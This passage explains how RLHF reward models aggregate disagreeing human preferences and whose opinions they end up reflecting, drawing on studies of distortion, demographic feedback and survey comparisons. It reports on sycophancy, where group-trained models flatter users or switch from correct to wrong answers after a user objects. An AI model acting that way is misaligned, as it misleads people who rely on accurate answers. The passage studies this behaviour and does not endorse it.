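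Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A is chosen over B by 60% of people and over C by 60%, for an average of 60%. B is chosen over A by only 40% but over C by everyone, for an average of 70%. The reward model gives B the highest score, and its best-fitting scores predict that about 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. A developer can therefore change whether A or B scores higher by choosing which other responses labelers compare.

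Labelers could also exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. *Distributional Preference Learning* notes that the Borda count is well known for rewarding such misreporting.

### When the minority cares more

Comparisons also leave out how much each person gains. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from response A and nothing from response B, while 40% gain 5 from B and nothing from A. The average gain is 0.6 from A and 2.0 from B. If everyone chooses the response that benefits them, A gets 60% of the choices and the higher score. A policy that starts out giving A and B equally often produces an average gain of 1.3. After training with $\beta=0.1$, it gives A 98% of the time, and the average gain falls by more than half, to 0.62.

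*Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but deprives some students of information they rely on.

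More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't solve this. The votes would also be 60/40 if the majority gained 5 and the minority gained 1, so nobody can work out the average gains from the votes alone. Maximising the average may not always be the right goal for a developer either, because it could let a small group with extreme preferences override everyone else.

Real choices are less consistent than in this example, which helps the reward model reflect how strongly people feel. People who care a lot choose the same way nearly every time, while people who barely care may choose almost at random. If each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own gains as rewards, the 60% who mildly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, and the 40% who strongly prefer B choose it 99% of the time. A then gets 44% of all choices, and the pooled model correctly scores B higher. The model would score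 A higher if people with the mild preference chose A more than about 83% of the time.

### How much welfare pooled comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this link between consistency and strength of preference to calculate how large the loss can be. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. For a given population, they divide the highest possible average utility by the average under the trained policy. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across populations. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, another policy would have produced twice the average utility.

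The answer depends on how sharply people choose, written $k$ here because $\beta$ already stands for the penalty. A person picks one response over another with probability $\sigma(k \times \text{difference in utility})$. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses. For RLHF without a penalty, the square of this number is an upper limit.

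| $k$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with $k=5$ shows. One-fifth of people value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all other responses at 0.1. The first group chooses A over another response 99.3% of the time, and the rest choose against it about 62% of the time. Every response therefore wins about half its comparisons, so the data look like random choices, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others only 0.08.

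The penalty can make RLHF much worse. In the example with three responses, B outscored A because B always beat C. Gölz and colleagues build an extreme case in which labelers compare nearly every response with one popular alternative, which the starting model almost never produces. The penalty keeps the policy from adopting the popular response, leaving it to choose between two others whose scores depend almost entirely on how often labelers preferred them to the popular one. The loss can grow exponentially with $k$.

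That extreme case needs a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model gives. It is still unknown whether RLHF can do as badly without the mismatch. Most of InstructGPT's training comparisons were between responses from OpenAI's own supervised models, so the extreme case probably has little bearing on that model. All of these figures are worst cases for a single prompt, not estimates of the harm any real model does, and they concern only the average over everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion for separate groups.

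### Training on vote shares

A developer who has several labels for each pair can train on the vote share instead of the majority's choice. If a share $c$ of labelers chose the first response and $d$ is its lead in score, the loss for the pair is

$$-c\log\sigma(d) - (1-c)\log\sigma(-d)$$

When labelers split 60/40 on a pair, this loss is lowest at the score gap of 0.41 found above. Replacing the split with a majority label sets $c$ to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and training pushes the scores apart as hard as it would for a unanimous pair.

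Training on vote shares instead of majority labels can change the policy, but how much depends on the split. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy trained on an exact 51/49 share gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, whereas training on the majority label could push this close to 100%. With a 60/40 split, the policy trained on vote shares gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

Fang and colleagues found little consistent difference in accuracy between reward models trained on majority labels and those trained on vote shares. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, majority labels did better on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and vote shares on another (59.3% against 57.1%). But predicted probabilities tended to be less accurate with majority labels. When the researchers used the reward models to train policies, the policy based on majority labels deteriorated quickly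 as it learned to exploit errors in its reward model. They scored the policies' responses with another reward model, so the test doesn't show what people would have thought of them.

Dropping contested pairs is simpler, but it changes what the reward model learns. For *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study of summarization, Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement was the least accurate, and the model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, ahead of one trained only on the pairs with the most agreement. The high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, but only 0.35 with their ratings of coherence. For the model trained on a range, the correlations were 0.35 for consistency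 and 0.54 for coherence. Filtering for agreement can therefore favour the qualities that people find easiest to agree on.

### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

A gap near zero can mean that two responses are equally good or that half of people strongly prefer each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* separates these cases by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and

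$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved the training by including ties and the strength of each preference. Their models ranked a contested pair as more contested than an agreed one 58% to 65% of the time, up from slightly below half for ordinary reward models, with similar pair accuracy. That is an improvement, but still a poor detector.

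Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. A 60/40 split is consistent with a difference in means of 0.25 and a combined spread of 1, but also with a difference of 2.5 and a combined spread of 10. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two rough quality labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low threshold and a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and two responses each have a 50% chance of clearing the high one. The first has a 90% chance of clearing the low one, and the second has a 60% chance. Both have a mean of 1, but their spreads are about 0.8 and 3.9, so people disagree much more about the second.

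With these labels, accuracy on the first benchmark rose from 73.2% to between 78% and 82% for models trained on MultiPref. But the labels came from a stronger reward model or an AI judge, and the ordinary models were trained without them, so some of the gain may come from the extra information about quality rather than from representing disagreement. On the second benchmark, the version with labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a plain model trained on vote shares.

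If a developer trains the policy on the mean of the predicted scores, their spread has no direct effect on the policy's responses. The developer can instead subtract some of the spread from the mean, so that divisive responses score lower. *Distributional Preference Learning* tested a strong form of this on reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, one reward model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time when it used the mean, and 13% of the time when it used a value near the bottom of the predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. Fang and colleagues also got better results by penalising the spread when they used a reward model to select the best of several responses.

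This caution suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but it can work against a minority with strong preferences. In the example where 40% of people gain 5 from B, B's gains have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.4, while A's have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean puts A ahead again, although a reward model using the means alone would choose B.

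### Regularising rewards on subjective prompts

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed a method for datasets with only one label per pair. They asked the language model Llama-3 70B to judge each pair ten times and turned its votes into a margin $m$, which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for six votes to four, and 0 for an even split. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-m\big)$$

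The margin makes training push the two responses' scores apart more strongly when labelers agree. If the preferred response already scores 1 point higher, the push has a strength of 0.50 for a unanimous pair and 0.27 for an evenly split one. This makes the score gap on contested pairs smaller relative to the gap on other pairs, but does not directly shrink it.

The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response, and the researchers compared these estimates with the reward model's predictions. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The improvement is small, and both the estimates and the predictions are substitutes for real votes. Ten samples from one language model may reflect that model's uncertainty more than disagreement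 among the public. The researchers did not train a policy with the new rewards, so the experiment shows only that the method describes likely disagreement slightly better.

### Changing how the policy is trained

Because even an exact reward model can lead to a 98% policy, some remedies leave the rewards alone and change the policy's goal. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with the logarithm of the policy's own probability:

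$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The best policy now gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. For a reward gap of 0.41, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60/40, whatever the starting model's odds were. This goal rewards variety and could encourage nonsense, so the researchers use a version limited to responses that resemble natural language. In tests on two language models, this version reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's proportions by 29% and 41%. The policies still did not match those proportions, and the researchers measured the match against the reward model, not against people.

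Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with the vote shares between pairs of answers. It uses them to find a policy that would win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same distance of the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a limit on that distance. In the example where C's presence lifted B above A, Nash learning without such a limit would choose A, because A beats both B and C. But it would also choose A every time if people simply split 60/40 in A's favor, so the minority would never get the answer it prefers, even though the method protects against large average losses.

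Preference matching gives the minority a share of the responses, but the size of that share depends on how the labelers are split. If 60% of labelers prefer A and only 30% of users do, a policy that matches the reward model perfectly will still give A 60% of the time.

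## Training models on the feedback of one demographic group

The most direct way to test how much the choice of labelers matters is to train copies of one model on feedback from different groups and compare the copies. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for gender, ethnicity and political orientation in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*.

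The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. About 68% were White and 13% were Black, and 19% of all participants were conservative. Each participant read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. A model without safety training wrote the responses. It was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the participants saw both kind and offensive responses.

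The groups' ratings differed on average. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the gaps in the share of people are smaller. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of White participants found a response emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. Conservatives also gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals, by about 27% in odds. If half of liberals found a response emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would.

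### One model for each group's ratings

The researchers trained seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using DPO without a separate reward model. The experiment therefore measures how a group's feedback changes the finished model, not what a reward model learns from it. To compare two groups, they trained one copy of each model on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the copies' responses, and the researchers pooled the score differences across the seven models.

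| Feedback compared | Trait | Pooled difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

GPT-4o-mini scored each response 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means that about five more responses per hundred counted as emotionally aware when models were trained on liberals' feedback. Toxicity scores could take any value from 0 to 1, and training on women's feedback lowered the average by the equivalent of 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

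Few users would notice differences of this size in a single conversation, but the differences in emotional awareness are large compared with the total effect of training. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by 0.083 over the untrained models, and the gap between models trained on liberal and conservative feedback is more than half of that improvement. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between models trained on female and male feedback.

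Repeating the training on seven models shows that the result doesn't depend on one model. But all seven learned from the same people, so the low p-values don't rule out that other participants might have produced a different gap. The 138 Black participants gave five ratings each, so the models in the ethnicity comparison had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness per group. Each participant also rated responses drawn at random, so the two groups probably rated partly different responses.

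A higher score also may not mean a better model for the people who gave the feedback. In all three comparisons, the model trained on feedback from the group that judged responses more harshly scored better. But the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which matched two human experts' judgments 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. Black participants weren't asked to compare the trained models, and they might have found the one trained on their group's feedback more emotionally aware.

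Group differences appeared only in the trait that the researchers trained on. Female and male toxicity feedback produced no significant difference in emotional awareness (p = 0.860), and toxicity did not differ significantly between the liberal and conservative models (p = 0.500) or the White and Black models (p = 0.880). Training on everyone's toxicity ratings did raise emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness itself, but the size of this side effect didn't clearly depend on whose feedback the model had learned from.

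### Rating scales and disagreement compared with the choice of group

Ali and colleagues also kept the participants the same and changed how they processed the toxicity ratings. They merged the five-point scale into three or two points and tried five ways of handling disagreement. Disagreement was common, with participants giving identical ratings to only about 15% of the responses.

| Toxicity ratings used in training | Change in toxicity from the untrained models |
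|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One participant's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Using a five-point rating scale instead of a two-point one made a difference of 0.044, slightly more than the 0.035 difference between training on female and male feedback. Keeping every rating instead of only the most common one made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the gender difference. Even with a balanced group of labelers, then, how a developer combines their ratings could affect the model more than the labelers' gender does.

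Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. The amount of data could also explain part of the result. Each response had about three ratings, so keeping every rating gave the models roughly three times as many labels as a majority vote, and keeping only unanimous responses discarded most of the data.

The result for averages helps distinguish between these explanations. Averaging also leaves one label per response, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating and much better than the majority vote. When about three people rate a response on a five-point scale, often no rating has a majority. If two participants choose "disagree" and "strongly agree", the majority rule picks one of those ratings at random, while the average is close to neutral. This would explain why the majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. The experiment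 is good evidence against majority votes among two or three people on a five-point scale, but it doesn't show that a majority vote among 20 people would do as badly.

### Testing each group's classifier on the other group

If groups have distinct preferences, a model trained on one group's judgments should predict that group better than a model trained on another's. *Whose Preferences?* tested this on judgments about fairness in content moderation. Participants saw pairs of nearly identical comments, many of them toxic. The comments in each pair mentioned different groups, such as Catholics and women, and participants judged whether a moderator could fairly delete one and keep the other. The study used 1,500 pairs on which people had disagreed in earlier work and collected judgments from 1,000 people.

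Participants with only a high school education had 21% lower odds of accepting different treatment of the two comments than participants with a bachelor's degree did. Men and women hardly differed in their opinions.

The researchers then combined the new judgments with the earlier ones and trained a classifier on each group's judgments. The classifiers used BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Like reward models, they predicted human judgments, but the researchers did not use them to train a policy. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

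| Group whose judgments the classifier predicts | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White participants | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-White participants | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |
| Democrats | 57.7% | 58.0% (Republicans) |
| Republicans | 58.9% | 58.8% (Democrats) |

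White participants and people under 38 were the only groups whose judgments were clearly better predicted by a classifier trained on their own group. In both cases, that classifier also did better on the other group. The most likely explanation is that some groups supplied more data or more consistent data. The researchers mention both possibilities. Whether the training judgments came from Democrats or Republicans made almost no difference.

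The test has a serious limit. Most of the earlier data recorded what participants thought the average American would say, so the classifiers had to predict those guesses instead of participants' own opinions. Participants' opinions matched their guesses between 73% and 90% of the time, depending on the group, with the lowest rate among LGBTQ+ participants. Two groups with different opinions may have similar ideas of what the average American would say, which would hide any advantage of training a classifier on a group's own data.

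The researchers also combined the group classifiers by majority vote, giving each the same weight. For eight of nine groups, the combination was more accurate than a single classifier trained on all the data. They suggest that equal weighting reduces the influence of groups with more labels. But accuracy rose more for White participants (5.4 points) than for non-White participants (4.0 points), so much of the gain may come from averaging out the classifiers' errors, which often helps regardless of who supplied the labels.

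### How little group traits reveal about a person

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a model can learn to predict a person's judgments from their traits. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 US labelers had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or the safety of a conversation with an AI. They then trained Llama 3 8B, with an output layer like a reward model's, to predict each labeler's rating. They gave some versions only the text, and others the text plus the labeler's traits (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

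For labelers whose other ratings were in the training data, adding the traits improved predictions a little, and adding the number improved them much more. Using both was barely better than using the number alone. For labelers new to the model, the traits barely helped on any of the five tasks.

Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of traits was unique with people whose combination was common, to see why traits had helped with familiar labelers. Most of the improvement was for people with unique combinations. If a dataset has only one Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a doctorate, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her labeling habits without learning anything about Asian women or people with doctorates.

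The datasets covered only four traits and left out political views, which might matter more for some tasks. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, with traits improving predictions and identification numbers making them worse. But the weak effect of traits fits the PRISM results, where basic facts about a participant raised o3's accuracy by only about one point.

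These results are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer response A to response B. A survey of 500 women and 500 men would probably detect the difference. But someone who guesses A for every woman and B for every man will be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing anyone's gender. If the shares were 60% and 55%, knowing gender wouldn't improve the guesses, because A would be the best guess for everyone.

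Training can still turn a small difference into a large one, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both responses equally often, training on either group's choices widens that group's 55/45 split to 88/12.

| | Trained on women's choices | Trained on men's choices |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy gives A | 88% | 12% |
| Women who get the response they prefer | 54% | 46% |
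| Men who get the response they prefer | 46% | 54% |

The two policies behave very differently, but each suits its own group only slightly better than the other policy does. The labelers' gender can therefore have a clear effect in experiments that compare models' behaviour, but almost none in those that predict individuals' preferences.

### Giving each group its own model

Some researchers propose adapting a separate model to each group, so that nobody has to accept another group's preferences. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works and what else it changes, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 US groups defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status.

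The training data came from Pew opinion surveys instead of ratings of AI responses. Another language model rewrote each survey question as a message from a user and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. For each group, the reply that matched its most common answer became the preferred response, and a reply for any other answer became the rejected one. The researchers trained models on these pairs with DPO, again without a separate reward model. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone, and prompting the model with a one-line description of the group without any training. DPO matched the groups' opinions best.

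On 265 new questions, every group's model became better at choosing that group's most common answer, but some improved much more than others.

| Group | Before training | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 13 points |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 7 points |
| Women | 39% | 48% | 9 points |
| Men | 41% | 44% | 3 points |

The groups in each comparison had the same questions and the same number of training pairs. Democrats started ahead and gained more, so the gap between the parties doubled. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the original models may already have leaned towards left-of-centre US opinions, which would make them easier to move in that direction. They don't treat unequal gains as proof of unfairness, since members of some groups may agree less with each other.

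Unlike the fairness classifiers, these models learned something specific to their groups. On questions where two groups had different most common answers, a DPO model chose its own group's answer 41% of the time and the other group's 28% of the time, while the original models chose each 29% of the time. The training data made such a difference easier to learn because it left out questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer, and it treated each group as unanimous on the rest. For example, if 51% of Republicans gave one answer and 49% another, every training pair had the first as the preferred response.

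### Changes in sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Zhao and colleagues measured it in seven ways, using prompts that didn't state the user's group. Some tests checked whether the model gave up a correct answer when the user challenged it. Others used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, and an AI judge rated how strongly the model's reply affirmed each poster.

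Training on Republicans' answers made all four models less affirming, and training on Democrats' answers made three of the four more affirming. The gap between the two versions was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But the versions trained on Democrats' answers were less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. After a user said "I don't think that's right", the Llama model trained on Democrats' answers switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 18.5% of questions, compared with 25.3% for the one trained on Republicans' answers. The other three models differed in the same direction, by one to three percentage points.

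Since these changes run in opposite directions, they can cancel out in a single sycophancy score. In nine of the 52 DPO models, the average across the seven measures barely changed even though at least one measure changed by more than a standard deviation. Only three of the measures differed between groups by more than chance would explain: affirmation of the author and the two measures of how models respond to a challenge.

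Some of what the judge counted as affirmation may not have been flattery. In one post, a father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The model trained on Democrats' feedback called him a concerned parent but questioned his reasons, and the judge gave it 3 out of 5 for affirmation. The model trained on Republicans' feedback told him he had done nothing wrong and got 1. The most similar question in the training data was about encouraging girls. Democrats had most often said there was too little emphasis on it, and Republicans that the emphasis was about right. Zhao and colleagues accept that the models may have applied opinions learned in training to a new case instead of becoming more or less flattering.

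The researchers trained each adapted model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training, although this is less likely for the political results, which agreed across four original models. As a control, they suggest dividing people into groups at random and training a model for each group, which would also help in interpreting Ali and colleagues' results. If these models differed as much as those for Democrats and Republicans, the demographic labels would explain little.

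Sycophancy is a practical problem for a developer considering one model per group, because a user who chose a model for its politics would also get different handling of personal advice and factual challenges. The developer would have to test each group's model on each of these behaviours and decide which group a user belongs to. A low-income, college-educated, unmarried Republican woman fits five of the 13 groups, and Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that her own past choices would be a better guide than any of the five labels. If she held a minority view among Republicans, the Republican model might suit her worse than a general one, because its training used replies arguing for her view as examples of what to avoid.

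## Comparing finished reward models with public opinion surveys

The experiments on demographic groups all involved training new models. Outsiders who want to know whose opinions a reward model favours usually have only the finished model and few details about its labelers. They can still give it questions from an opinion survey and check whose answers its scores most resemble. Elle (2025) did this with seven open reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*.

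### Turning scores into opinion shares

Elle's main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups.

1. The reward model scores each possible answer separately. Its input each time is the question, the full list of choices and one answer. Elle leaves out the option of refusing to answer.
2. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
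3. Elle measures the distance between these shares and the shares of a group's members who gave each answer, then converts it into a match between 0 and 1.

In symbols, for a question $q$ with $N$ possible answers,

$$P(a\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}, \qquad \text{match}=1-\frac{\text{distance}}{N-1}$$

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one set of shares would have to move, and how many places along the answer scale, to match the other. Its largest possible value is $N-1$. Elle averages the match over all questions.

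Suppose a survey asks whether cities should ban cars from their centres, and a reward model gives the four answers the scores in the first row below. Raising $e$ to each score gives 2, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 8.

| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0 | |
| Reward model's shares | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | |
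| Group A | 25% | 35% | 20% | 20% | 0.967 |
| Group B | 10% | 70% | 15% | 5% | 0.867 |
| Group C | 20% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 0.867 |

The distance for Group A is the sum of the differences between the running totals, which are 25%, 62.5% and 87.5% for the reward model and 25%, 60% and 80% for the group. Dividing that sum, 0.10, by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a match of 0.967. Groups B and C have the same match, although 80% of B favour a ban and 60% of C oppose it.

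### Results for seven reward models

Elle also compared the reward models with PRISM's international respondents. The PRISM answers had no natural order, so Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the shares answer by answer. The last column below comes from BBQ, a test of stereotypes.

| Reward model | Match with all PRISM respondents | Tendency on BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia 7B | 0.930 | Often chose "unknown" |
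| Starling | 0.893 | Fairly accurate |
| Ultra | 0.887 | Fairly accurate |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.853 | Often chose the stereotype |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1B | 0.833 | Often chose "unknown" |
| LLM-Blender | 0.809 | Fairly accurate |
| Beaver | 0.732 | Often chose the stereotype, never "unknown" |

How closely a reward model matched a demographic group's opinions depended more on the model than on the group. But the groups tended to rank in a similar order across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

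Agreement between models was much stronger for some traits than for others. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.45 for regions and 0.42 for levels of education, the two traits in the headline result. On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

For traits with two groups, the correlation shows how the seven models split. The correlation of 0.43 for sex means that six models matched one sex better and the seventh matched the other better. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The correlation of 0.05 for US citizenship means that the models split five to two.

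BBQ contains questions that a stereotype might lead someone to answer wrongly. For example, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. In one version the Christian has confessed, and in the other nobody can tell, so the right answer is "unknown." When Elle left out the "unknown" answers, Beaver gave the stereotyped answer the higher score 50% of the time when it was correct and 60% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, Beaver favored the correct answer only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

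A second test, StereoSet, includes a sentence that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one unrelated to the context, such as "My dog wants a walk". Ultra and LLM-Blender tended to give the stereotypical sentence the highest score. Beaver, DeBERTa and Pythia 1B gave each kind the highest score about equally often. If a reward model can't distinguish a relevant sentence from an irrelevant one, its scores for survey answers are probably weak evidence of anyone's opinions.

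Finally, Elle tried to shift the results by describing a person in the prompt, using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the target group, or a question and answer about the person's background. The effects were statistically significant but small, at 0.06 to 0.15, and the models usually matched the target group better without the description. The descriptions also made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to favour stereotypes, but DeBERTa less likely.

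### The scale of the scores and evenly spread answers

Elle gives more weight to the ranking of the groups than to how closely each group matches the reward model, reasoning that training a policy depends on which answers score higher than others. But the ranking of the groups also depends on the size of the answers' scores. In the invented example, doubling all four scores keeps the answers in the same order but moves Group B ahead of Group A.

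| | Original scores | Scores doubled | All scores equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with Group A | 0.967 | 0.902 | 0.950 |
| Match with Group B | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.783 |
| Match with Group C | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.950 |

If a developer doubles the penalty strength $\beta$ as well as the rewards, the best policy stays the same. Two reward models can therefore be equivalent for training and still be closest to different groups. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the size of a reward gap meaning only as a prediction of labelers' choices between responses, and there is no reason that prediction should equal the share of Americans who hold an opinion.

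In the last column, a reward model that scores every answer the same matches Groups A and C at 0.950, even though it has learned nothing about cars, because their answers are spread almost evenly. It is therefore hard to tell whether 0.930 is impressive without knowing what equal scores would get on PRISM.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 language models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the choices, with a tendency to pick whichever was labeled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders, models with no training beyond pretraining spread their answers almost evenly across the choices. The models then appeared to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread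 answers, and the same explanation worked for other surveys used in earlier studies.

This could explain part of Elle's ordering. People with extreme political views probably give more lopsided answers than moderates do, so a reward model whose shares are spread fairly evenly across the answers would match people with extreme views poorly, whatever its labelers thought. Elle could test this by ranking the groups by how evenly their answers are spread and comparing that ranking with the models' orderings. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied the probabilities that language models give to answer labels, and reward scores may behave differently.

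Wording may also affect these comparisons. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes earlier work in which rephrasing questions and answers from the World Values Survey significantly changed language models' responses. Elle tried many prompt formats on one question and found no significant change in the ranking of its answers, but used a single format for the main results.

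Survey answers also differ from the responses that reward models learn to score. If a user asks a chatbot whether cities should ban cars, a labeler might prefer a summary of both sides to any of the four survey answers. Softmax divides 100% of the probability among those four answers, even if the reward model would score all of them below the summary.

### A newer test with chat responses

Most of Elle's reward models date from 2023. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested newer systems with text closer to real conversation. They matched statements from the World Values Survey with messages people had written for PRISM. GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each message that took opposite sides without quoting the survey. The researchers had each reply rewritten in 16 styles, which varied in length, difficulty, confidence and warmth.

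The researchers tested two reward models and four language models acting as judges. Without information about the user, the systems leaned towards replies with secular values, and towards long and confident ones. About 54% of the survey's 94,000 respondents were on the traditional side of its scale, so the secular lean doesn't match the majority.

The secular lean found in one study is hard to reconcile with the closest match found in the other, the American South, which is one of the more religious parts of the United States. The studies used different models and questions, so both results could be right. But the contrast gives reason to doubt that a match based on survey shares identifies the people whose values a reward model favours in conversation.

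Ghate and colleagues also tested the systems with a description of the user. Given about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their style preferences, the best system chose the matching reply about 75% of the time, up from 42% without a description. Information about values helped large language models acting as judges the most. When the user's values and style preferences favored different replies, the systems still tended to choose the one that matched the style preferences.

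Accuracy rose above 99% with only the relevant statements, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes in that condition. The benchmark contains 24 conversations, and no person chose between the replies.

### Choices that a reward model fails to learn

Even a close match with a group's opinions wouldn't show that its members had labeled the data. Starling's developers trained their reward model on an AI's judgments, so no people labeled its data, although human feedback may have shaped that AI. The match with less educated Americans also doesn't fit what is known about some labelers. OpenAssistant trained a larger relative of its DeBERTa reward model partly on comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project, where most of the surveyed labelers were graduates.

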